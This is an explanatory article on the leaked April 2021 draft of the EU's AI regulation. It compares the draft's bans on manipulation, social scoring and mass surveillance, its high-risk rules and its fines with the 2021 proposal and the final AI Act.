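# The April 2021 leak of the European Commission's draft AI regulation

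## How the draft came out and what it contained

In April 2021 journalists obtained a draft of the European Union's first general law on artificial intelligence (AI), about a week before the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published its official proposal on 21 April. The draft banned some uses of AI, including social scoring and indiscriminate surveillance, and set requirements for other uses that the Commission considered risky. The official proposal differed from the draft in many places. It later became the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and which the EU has since amended. The leaked text shows how Commission officials framed the bans before anyone outside the Commission had a formal say.

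Politico published the first report, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021), based on a copy of the draft it had obtained. Heikkilä reported that the Commission would ban certain uses of AI and keep other systems out of the EU unless they met its standards. Bloomberg had its own copy for *EU Poised to Set AI Rules That Would Ban Surveillance, Scoring* (2021), which appeared on 13 April and credited Politico with the earlier story. Within two days the draft was "doing the rounds", according to *EU Threatens €20m Fines For ‘Bad AI’* (2021) on the legal technology news site Artificial Lawyer.

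Sources differ slightly on the date of the leak. Hogan Lovells' *AI & Algorithms (Part 2)* (2021) puts it on Wednesday 14 April, and Tech Monitor, a technology news site, also says the text surfaced that Wednesday. An online archive lists Heikkilä's article under the same date. But TNW's *EU commission to take hard-line stance against ‘high-risk’ AI* (2021) came out on 13 April and already cited Heikkilä's leak, so Politico must have reported it by then. *61 MEPs urge the EU to ban biometric mass surveillance!* (2021), from the campaign Reclaim Your Face, also gives 13 April. The later date probably reflects when the full text reached readers outside the newsrooms. *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), on a Wolters Kluwer labour law blog, gives "early April", which is too vague to count against the other dates.

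### Where the draft stood in the making of an EU law

The Commission's departments first draft a law of this kind, together with an impact assessment, which is a study of the likely costs and effects. An internal panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, reviews the assessment. According to the Commission, the Board must give a positive opinion, with or without reservations, before the text can go forward for adoption. The text becomes a proposal only after the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, adopts it.

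The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, where ministers from the member states' governments sit. The two decide on an equal footing under what the EU calls the ordinary legislative procedure, as the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021) sets out for this file. Both can amend the proposal, and both must accept the same final text. Since the Commission had chosen the form of a regulation, the result would apply directly in every member state. (Artificial Lawyer told its readers that national parliaments would copy the rules into their own law, which is how an EU directive works.)

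Politico and Bloomberg had seen a draft that the Commission could still rewrite before adopting it, and that Parliament and Council could rewrite again before it became law. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor at Radboud University, told Tech Monitor to expect at least two more years of negotiation. It took more than three. The final act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reprints in *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, is dated 13 June 2024.

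### An earlier leak, and a ban that disappeared

Brussels reporters had obtained an earlier Commission draft on AI in January 2020, fifteen months before. It was a draft white paper, a policy document that sets out options for public comment before any legal text. In *Commission considers facial recognition ban in AI 'white paper'*, Stolton (2020) reported for the news site Euractiv that the Commission was considering a temporary ban on facial recognition by public and private bodies. The law firm Slaughter and May later quoted the wording, "a time-limited ban on the use of facial recognition technology in public spaces", with a suggested length of three to five years.

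The Commission soon dropped the proposed ban on facial recognition. A draft dated 21 January no longer mentioned it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. The white paper published on 19 February 2020 also left it out, as the civil liberties group Statewatch noted in *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*. The word "backtracks" somewhat overstates the change, because the ban was not among the three options that officials had recommended. Drozdiak (2020) reported this at the time in *Europe is mulling tough new limits on the use of facial recognition*, adding that officials had warned in the earlier draft that a ban "might hamper the development and uptake of this technology". Anyone who remembered the episode in April 2021 had good reason not to treat a leaked clause as settled policy.

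### The contents of the draft

The leaked draft ran to 81 pages, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021), and was titled "Regulation on a European Approach for Artificial Intelligence". Its broad definition of an AI system, which Tech Monitor printed, covered any software that was developed with one of the techniques in an annex and could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The duties fell mainly on "providers", who develop such systems, and "users", the organisations that deploy them, and also applied to companies outside the EU. Importers and distributors had lighter duties. The draft fully excluded AI "exclusively used for the operation of weapons or other military purposes".

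For everything else, the rules depended on what a system was for. In outline, Article 4 banned using AI to manipulate people to their detriment, exploit their vulnerabilities, or carry out indiscriminate surveillance or social scoring, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or traits and treating them worse as a result. Public authorities had an exemption from these bans on grounds of public security.

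Most of the regulation, however, dealt with high-risk systems, which providers could sell if they met certain requirements. Artificial Lawyer printed a list of nine kinds:

- dispatching emergency services
- admitting students to education and training, and assessing them
- recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers
- judging creditworthiness
- granting or withdrawing public benefits
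- assessing individuals in criminal investigations and prosecutions
- predicting crime or social unrest in order to direct patrols
- examining asylum and visa applications
- assisting judges, except in ancillary tasks

This list must have been incomplete, although the site called it full. Hogan Lovells and Science|Business both include remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by physical features such as the face), and Hogan Lovells adds safety components of essential public infrastructure. Bloomberg gave self-driving cars and remote surgery as examples. The Commission would have been able to extend the list later. Its officials were concerned about harms including injury, property damage, lost job opportunities and threats to democratic institutions.

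Providers of high-risk systems had to train and test them on good data, document how they worked, keep records, and make sure the systems were accurate and secure. A person had to be able to oversee each system, and the BBC's *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* reported that it also needed a stop button or an equivalent way to shut it down at once. Providers had to enter each system in a public database, although public-sector systems were exempt according to Tech Monitor's summary. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and, where personal data was involved, assess the effects on data protection.

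The conformity assessment, the check that a system met these requirements, took one of two forms. For some systems, an outside body would inspect the product and issue a certificate, valid for up to five years according to Bloomberg. For many others, the provider would do the check alone. Marcel Kolaja, a Czech MEP, wrote in *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence* (2021) that the provider would prepare the technical documentation, compare its system with the requirements, and declare that the system complied. No authority would have to approve the result. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, noted in *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses* (2021) that an outside body had to assess remote biometric identification systems and that authorities had to authorise their use in advance.

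The draft also included lighter disclosure duties. Chatbots and similar systems had to tell people they were dealing with a machine, unless this was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use". Organisations that used emotion recognition or deepfakes had to say so. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Considerations on the EU proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI)* (2021), the deepfake rule covered software that generates or manipulates images, audio or video.

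National authorities would enforce the rules. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board, with a representative from each member state, would help keep their decisions consistent and advise the Commission on what counts as high-risk. The draft also encouraged member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies could test new systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Small companies would have first access.

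### The Commission's response

A Commission spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC that "we do not comment on leaks", that the Commission would adopt its framework on 21 April, and that any text seen earlier was "by definition not 'legitimate'". The news site Verdict reprinted the statement. The Commission had given Drozdiak much the same answer about the white paper in 2020.

This was a refusal to confirm the text, but not a claim that it was forged. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went a little further on 10 May, after the proposal was out, in a reply to MEPs who had written about the leak. The leaked document, von der Leyen (2021) wrote, "was not published by the Commission and does not reflect our final position". By saying "final position", she came close to conceding that it reflected an earlier one. The text also reads like a working document. In the passages that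 Artificial Lawyer reproduced, the drafters had left alternative words in square brackets and, after a list of fundamental rights, a note to themselves: "longer list of rights can be specified if necessary".

### The late draft and the fines

On 20 April, the day before publication, the French news outlet Contexte reported on a revised Commission text. Foo (2021) reviewed this late draft for Reuters and reported first on the fines, which had increased.

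The leaked draft set a maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Artificial Lawyer and Verdict took this to apply to any breach of the rules. Hogan Lovells read it as applying only to prohibited practices and to giving false information to conformity assessment bodies, with member states setting the penalties for everything else. Bloomberg's report supports this narrower reading, but adds failure to cooperate with national authorities to the list of offences. The late draft raised the maximum to €30 million or 6% for prohibited practices and set a separate limit of 2% for misleading the authorities.

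The proposal kept those figures and filled in the rest. As the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Key provisions of the Draft AI Regulation*, it had three levels:

- €30 million or 6% for prohibited practices, and for breaking the rules on the data behind high-risk systems
- €20 million or 4% for breaking any other requirement
- €10 million or 2% for giving authorities incorrect information

The higher of the two amounts applied, so the percentage set the maximum fine once a company's turnover passed €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice rose from €400 million in the leaked draft to €600 million in the proposal. If Hogan Lovells read the leaked draft correctly, the revision also halved the maximum for false information and set a common EU ceiling for ordinary breaches, which the draft had left to national law. Parliament and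 Council raised the top level again in their political agreement of December 2023, to €35 million or 7% of turnover according to the training company LearnFormula, and the AI Act keeps that figure.

### Why the January date matters

In April 2021, lawyers at Allen & Overy compared the two texts and wrote in *European Union* (2021) that the proposal differed "substantially" from the draft "leaked last week". The leaked draft was already old when it came out, so the Commission had more than a week to make the changes and need not have made them in response to the outcry. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, dates the draft to January 2021 in *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), as do Reclaim Your Face and Tech Monitor. None of them explains how they know, and EDRi belongs to the Reclaim Your Face coalition,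 so there are perhaps only two independent sources. The bracketed drafting notes in the leaked text also fit an early date.

If the leaked draft dates from January, comparing it with the proposal covers about three months of revision. Civil society groups called for limits on biometric surveillance in January. On 8 March, 116 MEPs wrote to von der Leyen raising the possibility of a ban on AI applications incompatible with fundamental rights, and on 29 March she promised stronger measures against such applications, according to eucrim's *Plans to Regulate AI Technology Enabling Biometric Mass Surveillance under Fire*. The Commission's departments were also revising the impact assessment. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had given it a negative opinion after meeting on 16 December 2020, and the European Commission's *Impact assessment/Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial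 Intelligence* reproduces that opinion. The revised version received a positive opinion in March 2021, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). Any of these events could have changed the text before Politico published the draft.

Some of the changes had little to do with the clauses that made the news. The leaked draft required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be free to disregard it "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Wolters Kluwer blog found that the proposal dropped this protection but added a mention of self-employed and platform workers. No version from February or March is public to help date such edits, and a few may well have been made in the final week.

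Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, suggested to Tech Monitor that people leak documents to gauge the reaction. If someone gave this draft to the press for that reason, its date means the public was probably reacting to a version the Commission had already revised.

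## The bans on manipulation and social scoring

The Commission rewrote its ban on manipulation almost completely before publishing the proposal, and Parliament and Council later reversed some of those changes. The ban on social scoring probably applied to both companies and public authorities in the leaked draft. The published proposal limited it to public authorities, but it now applies to both.

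Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In one, a shopping app uses data on how people use their phones to predict when they are in a low mood, and sends them offers then. In the other, a private landlord uses software that scores prospective tenants on their social media posts.

### Manipulation in the leaked draft

Article 4 had two clauses on manipulation. The first, quoted by the BBC, covered AI systems that manipulated "human behaviour, opinions or decisions" and so caused a person to "behave, form an opinion or take a decision to their detriment". The second, quoted by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), covered any system that used "information or prediction about a person or group of persons" to target their vulnerabilities.

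These clauses were broad. The first could cover a system that only changed what someone thought, even if nobody intended it to. The second did not define "vulnerabilities", so debt, grief or loneliness might count as readily as old age.

Both quotations have gaps. The BBC's has an ellipsis just before the words about detriment. The missing words may have been about interfaces, because a report on All Global News gives dark patterns, interface designs that mislead people, as an example of what Article 4 banned. EPIC ended its quotation of the second clause with a full stop in square brackets, which usually means that the original sentence continued, possibly with a requirement of detriment as well. The BBC and The Verge's *The EU is considering a ban on AI for mass surveillance* both quote the phrase with "detriment". Silicon UK, which was relaying other reports, wrote instead that the banned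 systems had to "cause harm", which would put the draft closer to the proposal.

The shopping app uses a prediction about a person to target them at a weak moment, which is almost exactly what the second clause described. The draft banned the app if the clause ended where EPIC's quotation ends. If the clause also required detriment, the ban would have depended on whether buying a coat on a bad evening counts as detriment to the buyer. The All Global News report warned against concluding that the draft would immediately outlaw behavioural advertising, on which Google and Facebook depend.

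Daniel Leufer, Europe policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, asked on Twitter as soon as the draft came out, "How do we determine what is to somebody's detriment? And who assesses this?" These questions are a good reason for a narrower ban. A company that risks a fine of 4% of its turnover needs to know whether a product is legal before launching it, and authorities in 27 countries could easily give different answers. Detriment is even harder to judge for opinions, because an official would have to decide which opinions are bad for the people who hold them.

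Leufer told The Verge that unclear language "would create serious room for loopholes", and he thought other parts of Article 4 too lenient, so he was not asking for a weaker law. His objection is unlikely to have caused the rewriting, because the draft was probably already old when he spoke.

### What the proposal added and dropped

The European Commission kept both clauses in the official text but added conditions. The first applied only to "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", which Recital 16 in the explanatory preamble described as components that people cannot perceive. It no longer covered effects on opinions, and the system had to "materially" distort a person's behaviour. It also required intent, since it covered techniques deployed "in order to" distort behaviour. According to the recital, authorities could not presume intent if the distortion came from factors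 outside the system that the provider or user did not control.

The second clause no longer referred to information and predictions. This widened it in one respect, because a toy can exploit the trust of small children without holding data on any of them. But the clause now covered only vulnerabilities that a specific group had because of age or a physical or mental disability, so it no longer protected people on the ground that they were in debt or in mourning.

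In both clauses, the Commission replaced "detriment" with physical or psychological harm, so a purely financial loss was not enough. But it also widened the clauses to cover harm to a third person and harm that was only likely.

The proposal's explanatory memorandum partly explains why the Commission drew the line here. It suggests that existing law on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other manipulative practices that affect adults. The new ban was for what those laws missed, so the Commission's examples were extreme. In a briefing, an official described an inaudible sound in truck drivers' cabins that makes them drive for longer than is safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. The other example was a talking doll that draws a child into dangerous games. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, gave a similar toy as an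 example when she presented the proposal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021).

The shopping app would almost certainly have fallen outside the ban. Its users can see the offers, even if they do not know why the offers arrive when they do. A low mood is not an age or a disability, though an app that singled out people with clinical depression might have come within the second clause. Overspending is a financial harm, which would not have counted unless someone could show that it also damaged the buyer's mental health.

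### The case against the harm test

The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the truck and doll examples "border on the fantastical", but they objected most strongly to the harm test. They adopt a definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly using another person's decision-making for one's own ends by exploiting some vulnerability. The proposal included versions of several of these conditions, but also made the ban depend on likely harm. A company could therefore manipulate people covertly, deliberately and for profit, as long as no individual was likely to suffer physical or psychological harm.

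Such harm is often difficult to prove because it builds up gradually, with no single event serious enough to cross a threshold. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius draw a comparison with the law on violence between partners, which increasingly covers patterns of control as well as single assaults. They also point out that users of a service can harm each other, for example through discriminatory ratings on a dating app, and they read recital 16 as excluding such cases. The proposal also did not make clear which company would be breaking the law when one sorts people by emotion and another uses the result to hurt them.

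The intent requirement had a similar weakness. A vendor can sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. Few vendors would admit to a manipulative purpose anyway. According to the article, some companies already market software for spying on partners as a way to keep track of children.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also doubted that the ban added much to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive already prohibits commercial practices that materially distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or of the average member of a group that is vulnerable through infirmity, age or credulity. It does not require physical or psychological harm, so the shopping app could have broken the directive while complying with the proposal. The proposal went further by covering decisions outside commerce and by banning the sale of manipulative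 systems as well as their use, but its harm test offset much of that gain. *AIA in-depth #2*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, likewise found the ban limited to "a very rare and narrow set of practices".

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to Canadian law for a possible answer to Leufer's question. Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector lets organisations use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. An authority enforcing such a rule applies an ordinary social standard and does not have to work out what is good for each individual. This is still less predictable than a test of physical or psychological harm, but the harm test was predictable mainly because it left very little for the ban to cover.

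### Manipulation in the AI Act today

Parliament and Council widened both clauses. The current text, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. *Recital 29* of the Act's preamble extends this to techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. The distortion of behaviour can now be either the system's objective or its effect, so an authority no longer has to prove that the company intended it. However, the word "purposefully" seems to keep some requirement of intent for the technique itself.

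The first clause again covers decisions. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The clause still omits opinions, which the leaked draft had included, so a system that changes only what people believe is outside the ban.

The harm must now be "significant", but it no longer has to be physical or psychological. Recital 29 includes serious damage to financial interests. The first clause also covers harm to a group.

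The clause on vulnerabilities again protects individuals, and it adds "a specific social or economic situation" to age and disability as a third ground. A version under discussion in 2023 also included a person's "known or predicted personality traits", which would have partly restored the leaked draft's concern with predictions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objected that the amendments used the term "personality traits" six times without defining it. The final clause does not contain the term.

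The EU amended Article 5 in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but did not change the wording on manipulation, vulnerabilities and social scoring. It added bans on AI systems that produce sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. These bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The new clauses also use the word "manipulates", but there it refers to altering images.

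The main guide to interpreting the older bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. According to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*, the banned practices include AI-enabled dark patterns that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments".

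This means the law could again cover the shopping app. Timing offers to a predicted low mood could well be a manipulative technique, and the seller can no longer argue that losing money is not harm. An authority would still have to find that the offers appreciably impaired the buyer's judgement and that the harm was significant. A run of purchases on credit that left the buyer in serious debt might qualify as significant harm, but one unwanted coat would hardly do so. The clause on vulnerabilities would apply only if the app exploited something like a depressive disorder or existing debts, since a passing mood is neither a disability nor a social or economic situation. The leaked draft, as quoted, would have covered the app more easily than the present law does.

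Leufer also asked who would assess such things. Since 2 August 2025, each member state's designated authorities have been able to enforce Article 5, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the EU's own institutions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized", so authorities in different countries could still reach different answers.

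### Whom the draft's scoring ban bound

None of the press accounts of the leaked draft limits the scoring ban to public bodies. Bloomberg reported that the draft would ban AI systems used for social scoring throughout the EU, and that companies developing prohibited systems could face fines. Business Recorder's *EU wants to ban use of AI for surveillance* connected the ban with criticism that companies misuse such technology in hiring and lending, although this seems to be background added by the reporter, not the Commission's wording. The accounts suggest that the ban applied to everyone, apart from any uses the public-security exemption allowed the authorities.

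The ban on social scoring had a large exception. Verdict quoted the draft as restricting scoring unless it was done "for a specific legitimate purpose of evaluation and classification". Science|Business described the banned systems as "general purpose" ones that could lead to discrimination. The two descriptions are consistent. A bank that scores a customer to decide on a loan has one specific purpose, whereas a general-purpose score is used across different parts of a person's life, as in Verdict's account of China, where people who play loud music in public can face restrictions on travel or education.

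The exception also explains how the draft could ban scoring and still list credit checks and recruitment software as high-risk instead of banning them. The ban therefore probably did not cover Business Recorder's two examples, hiring and lending.

Leufer told The Verge that the draft's definition of social scoring was too narrow because it included only assessments of trustworthiness. It would not have covered a system that decides whether someone receives welfare benefits without assessing their trustworthiness.

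The landlord's software judges trustworthiness from social behaviour, so the ban applied to it on its face. But choosing a tenant is a specific purpose, and most people would call it legitimate, so the exception would probably have excused the landlord. The quoted wording leaves unclear whether "legitimate" also applied to the method. If it did, an authority could have questioned whether an applicant's holiday photographs were relevant to paying rent.

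### The proposal's limit to public authorities

The proposal banned social scoring only "by public authorities or on their behalf". But according to the Law Society of Ireland, Vestager said at the launch that any scoring system that ranked people on their social behaviour would be prohibited.

The Commission also dropped the exception for specific legitimate purposes. The phrase "general purpose" survived in recital 17, but the article itself turned on what happened to people as a result of the score. An authority broke the rule if it assessed people's trustworthiness over a period of time, and the score led to either of two outcomes:

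- worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
- worse treatment that was unjustified, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour

Meeting either test for social scoring was sufficient. A housing office that moved a family down its waiting list over unpaid library fines would meet the first, because the fines are unrelated to housing. An office that barred someone from benefits for years over one late form could meet the second, because the penalty is disproportionate, even though it belongs to the same context as the data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that the Commission gave the example of a system that uses trivial facts about parents, such as a divorce or a missed doctor's appointment, to identify children at risk.

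They found the idea of a context hard to apply. Credit card records and welfare payments might be unrelated, or they might share a context because both concern money. They also expected disputes over what it means for a score to "lead to" an outcome. The vendor would blame the authority that used the score, the authority would say the score was only one factor, and possibly nobody would be liable.

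They also saw no clear reason to exempt the private sector. Companies control delivery, telecommunications and transport, and losing access to these can damage a person's life as badly as losing a public service.

The ban therefore did not stop the private landlord, but it could apply to a city housing department that used the same software, or to a company that chose tenants on the city's behalf. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the ban would probably stop public employers from running automated checks on job applicants' social media, because the posts come from an unrelated context, and the same reasoning would apply to a city's tenants.

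### Scoring by private actors under the AI Act

The AI Act extended the ban to private actors by deleting the words that had limited it to public authorities. It also removed the reference to trustworthiness, which addresses Leufer's objection about welfare systems. The current clause, printed in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers any AI system that evaluates or classifies people or groups over a certain period based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including characteristics the system has only inferred. The two tests remain almost as the Commission wrote them. According to a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, the 2025 guidelines apply the ban "across both public and private sectors". BusinessWorld gives the example of welfare agencies and other public or private bodies that score people on unrelated data such as their origin or race.

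The landlord is now probably breaking the law, because people write most of their posts for friends, in a context unrelated to renting a flat, and a refusal is unfavourable treatment. The result could be different if the software looked only for posts in which applicants boasted of wrecking their last home, since that behaviour is relevant to a tenancy and might justify refusing them.

The evaluation has to cover "a certain period of time", and a landlord who checks each applicant once might argue that a single check does not, even if it includes posts going back ten years. The landlord could also say that the score was only one of several considerations, a defence that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius foresaw in 2021.

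As Osborne Clarke's text shows, the Act does not impose obligations on individuals who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity". A person choosing a lodger for a spare room might be able to rely on this exclusion, but someone who lets flats for a living could hardly do so. The company that supplied the software could not, because the exclusion covers only users and Article 5 also forbids putting a prohibited system on the market.

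## Mass surveillance and facial recognition

Article 4 of the leaked draft banned indiscriminate surveillance but exempted public authorities acting for public security. Articles 42 and 43 allowed remote biometric identification in public places if an authority approved it in advance. Before publishing the proposal, the Commission replaced these provisions with a ban, subject to exceptions, on police identifying people in public in real time. The published rules were stricter than the draft for the police but looser for almost everyone else.

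### The ban on indiscriminate surveillance

Press reports quoted the ban in slightly different words. The BBC quoted "indiscriminate surveillance applied in a generalised manner". Silicon UK, relaying Politico, quoted a longer version, in which such surveillance "should be prohibited" when it applied "to all persons without differentiation". EU laws normally use "should" in the preamble and "shall" in the articles, so Politico was probably quoting the preamble.

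The ban covered many forms of surveillance besides cameras. GRC World Forums, a compliance news site, printed a list of methods that included "direct interception or gaining access to communication, location, metadata, or other personal data". The site attributes this list to the official proposal, which has no such clause. The list almost certainly comes from the leaked draft, because it matches The Verge's account of that draft, in which the ban extended to systems that track people directly or combine data from other sources. A company that bought location data from phone apps and used AI to follow a whole country's population would have been an obvious target.

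The draft was less clear about how general the surveillance had to be. In their letter *To the European Commission*, Breyer, Alametsä and colleagues (2021) objected that no system could affect "all natural persons", since there are eight billion of them. On that literal reading, the ban would not have covered any system.

Michael Veale, who later wrote the critique of the proposal with Zuiderveen Borgesius, gave a better explanation in a thread about the leaked draft. He read the wording as an echo of the EU Court of Justice's rulings on bulk data retention, where governments make telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down the EU's own data retention directive. In the passage that Just Security quotes, the Court objected that the directive covered "in a generalised manner, all persons" and all traffic data "without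 any differentiation, limitation or exception". The draft repeated these phrases almost exactly, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

The directive applied only in the EU, so the Court cannot have meant all of humanity by "all persons". If judges had read the ban the same way, it would have covered a system that watched everyone within its reach, whether or not there was a reason to. But an operator could then have limited the system to, for example, one district or a list of wanted people, and argued that the surveillance was no longer undifferentiated. Leufer called this ban "far too lenient".

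### The public-security exemption

Breyer and colleagues quoted Article 4(2), which exempted public authorities, and private companies working for them, when they acted "in order to safeguard public security". Science|Business also quoted a condition of "appropriate safeguards", though no account specifies what these were. EPIC quoted exemptions for "investigating serious crime and terrorism", which may have come from the same paragraph or from the rules on facial recognition.

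The exemption removed most of the protection that the Court's language had seemed to offer. Governments had defended data retention as a way to fight serious crime, but the Court still found that the directive went further than strictly necessary. The draft borrowed the Court's description of unlawful surveillance but exempted surveillance carried out for that same purpose. People could still have challenged a bulk surveillance programme under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the new regulation would not have helped them. The remaining ban applied mainly to companies, which is probably why Science|Business and *EU plan for risk-based AI rules to set fines* (Lomas, 2021) both described it as a ban on commercial mass surveillance.

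Veale pointed out that the exemption also let states use manipulative systems. Tech Monitor also lists manipulation among the practices for which the state and its contractors might be exempt. For example, the regulation would not have stopped a security agency from using chatbots that exploited teenagers' loneliness to steer them away from an extremist group.

The sources disagree about whether the exemption for public security covered social scoring. Veale wrote that it did not extend to general-purpose scoring. Science|Business names surveillance and scoring as banned practices, then reports that public authorities could carry out both for public security, which implies that the exemption covered scoring. Tech Monitor's summary also does not distinguish between the two.

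Veale's account is better supported, even though fewer sources share it. Saying that an exemption leaves out one item on a list requires checking the cross-references, and a journalist summarising 81 pages could easily miss the omission. Science|Business also seems to quote a different passage. Its wording, "for the purpose of safeguarding public security", does not match the phrase that Breyer and colleagues took from Article 4(2), and may come from the preamble, which helps to interpret the articles but cannot override them. Some doubt remains because nobody printed the paragraph in full. If Veale was right, the draft would have stopped governments from giving citizens a general score even for security reasons, but would not have stopped them from monitoring the whole population for those reasons.

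### Prior authorisation for facial recognition

Some early reports probably misread the surveillance ban as a ban on facial recognition. The BBC's article opened with this reading, and Biometric Update's *Draft EU rules would keep remote biometric identification under government thumb* interpreted Bloomberg as saying that most remote facial recognition would become illegal. Linklaters' *EU regulation of AI*, a law firm's summary of the leaked text, lists the surveillance ban separately from the obligations for biometrics in public spaces, and gives CCTV with facial recognition as an example of the technology subject to those obligations. Articles 42 and 43 would have had little purpose if Article 4 had already banned the systems they regulated.

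Lomas gives the most detailed account of the authorisation procedure. Besides the outside check and the data protection assessment, the authority had to consider how likely the system was to make errors when used for a particular purpose, and how much harm those errors would do, especially where accuracy varied with age, ethnicity, sex or disability. It also had to consider the effects on democratic and civic life, and whether it was necessary and proportionate to include particular people in the reference database, the collection of faces against which the system compares passers-by.

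These factors suggest that the authority approved a system for a given purpose rather than each use by the police. None of the accounts limits the procedure to the police or to live images, so it probably also applied to companies and to later searches of recordings.

Breyer and colleagues feared that the two articles would weaken existing protections. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already forbids most uses of biometric data unless a specific legal ground applies. A company or police force with an official authorisation might have argued that the authorisation provided such a ground, and the MEPs found nothing in the draft that clearly ruled this out.

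### The proposal's ban on real-time identification

The proposal contained neither the general surveillance ban nor the public-security exemption. Without the exemption, the bans on manipulation also applied to the police and other authorities.

The new ban, Article 5(1)(d), covered "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Under the preamble, reprinted in *Facial Recognition* (2021), a system worked in real time if it captured, compared and identified faces without significant delay, and the police could not avoid the ban by adding a short pause. Streets, stations, shops and cinemas normally counted as publicly accessible, but homes, offices and online spaces did not.

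The police could still use such systems for three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a terrorist attack, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety
- detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting the perpetrators or suspects of certain crimes

For the last of these, the crime had to be in one of the 32 categories in the EU's law on arrest warrants, which include terrorism, murder and rape, but also swindling, product piracy and forging official documents. National law also had to set a maximum sentence of at least three years for it. The Verge's *EU outlines wide-ranging AI regulation* wrongly described this as any crime with a minimum sentence of three years. Crimes outside the list did not qualify, whatever the sentence, and the three years referred to the maximum, so a forger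 who would probably get a suspended sentence could still qualify.

Each use needed authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority. The police had to show, with objective evidence or clear indications, that the use was necessary and proportionate, and had to limit it in time and place. In an emergency they could start without authorisation and request it during or after the use. The ban applied in full unless a member state passed detailed rules allowing the exceptions, and a state could choose to allow only some of them.

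Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it unclear what counted as an "individual use". A single authorisation might cover one operation at one station, or a standing search for every child on a missing persons list. The proposal did not explicitly require anyone to publish the number and type of authorisations, so the public could not easily find out which interpretation the authorities had adopted. The two scholars also inferred from the Court's rulings on data retention that public prosecutors were not neutral enough to give the authorisation.

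The ban left out many uses of facial recognition. On 26 April 2021, Microsoft and a research chair in Grenoble held a workshop on the proposal, whose participants included Commission officials, police, regulators and campaigners. The workshop's report, *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, lists the uses that participants agreed were still allowed. They included searches of stored images, live identification by shops, stadiums and transport companies, and live identification by public bodies for purposes other than law enforcement. The ban also did not apply to one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photograph.

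Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that Article 5(1)(d) banned only the use of these systems, so a European company could still sell them to police forces abroad for purposes that were illegal in the EU. They mention the French firm Idemia, which had sold facial recognition to the Shanghai police.

### Three cases under both texts

If the police put cameras outside a railway station for an afternoon to compare every passing face with a list of 500 wanted people, this was probably not indiscriminate surveillance under the leaked draft, because it was limited in time, place and target. The public-security exemption would have covered it anyway. The police needed authorisation, but no account mentions a closed list of crimes, though EPIC's phrase about serious crime and terrorism may come from one. The proposal was clearly stricter in this case. Everyone on the list had to fit one of the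 three purposes, and a judge or independent authority had to approve the operation. The police could not scan the crowd for petty thieves or for people who had merely attended a protest.

In the second case, a supermarket compares every customer with a list of suspected shoplifters. It acts for itself, so the exemption in the leaked draft would not have covered it. Hogan Lovells described the ban as applying to surveillance "across a population". One shop would hardly fit that description, though a chain that pooled sightings from a thousand branches might have. Either way, the supermarket would probably have needed authorisation under Articles 42 and 43.

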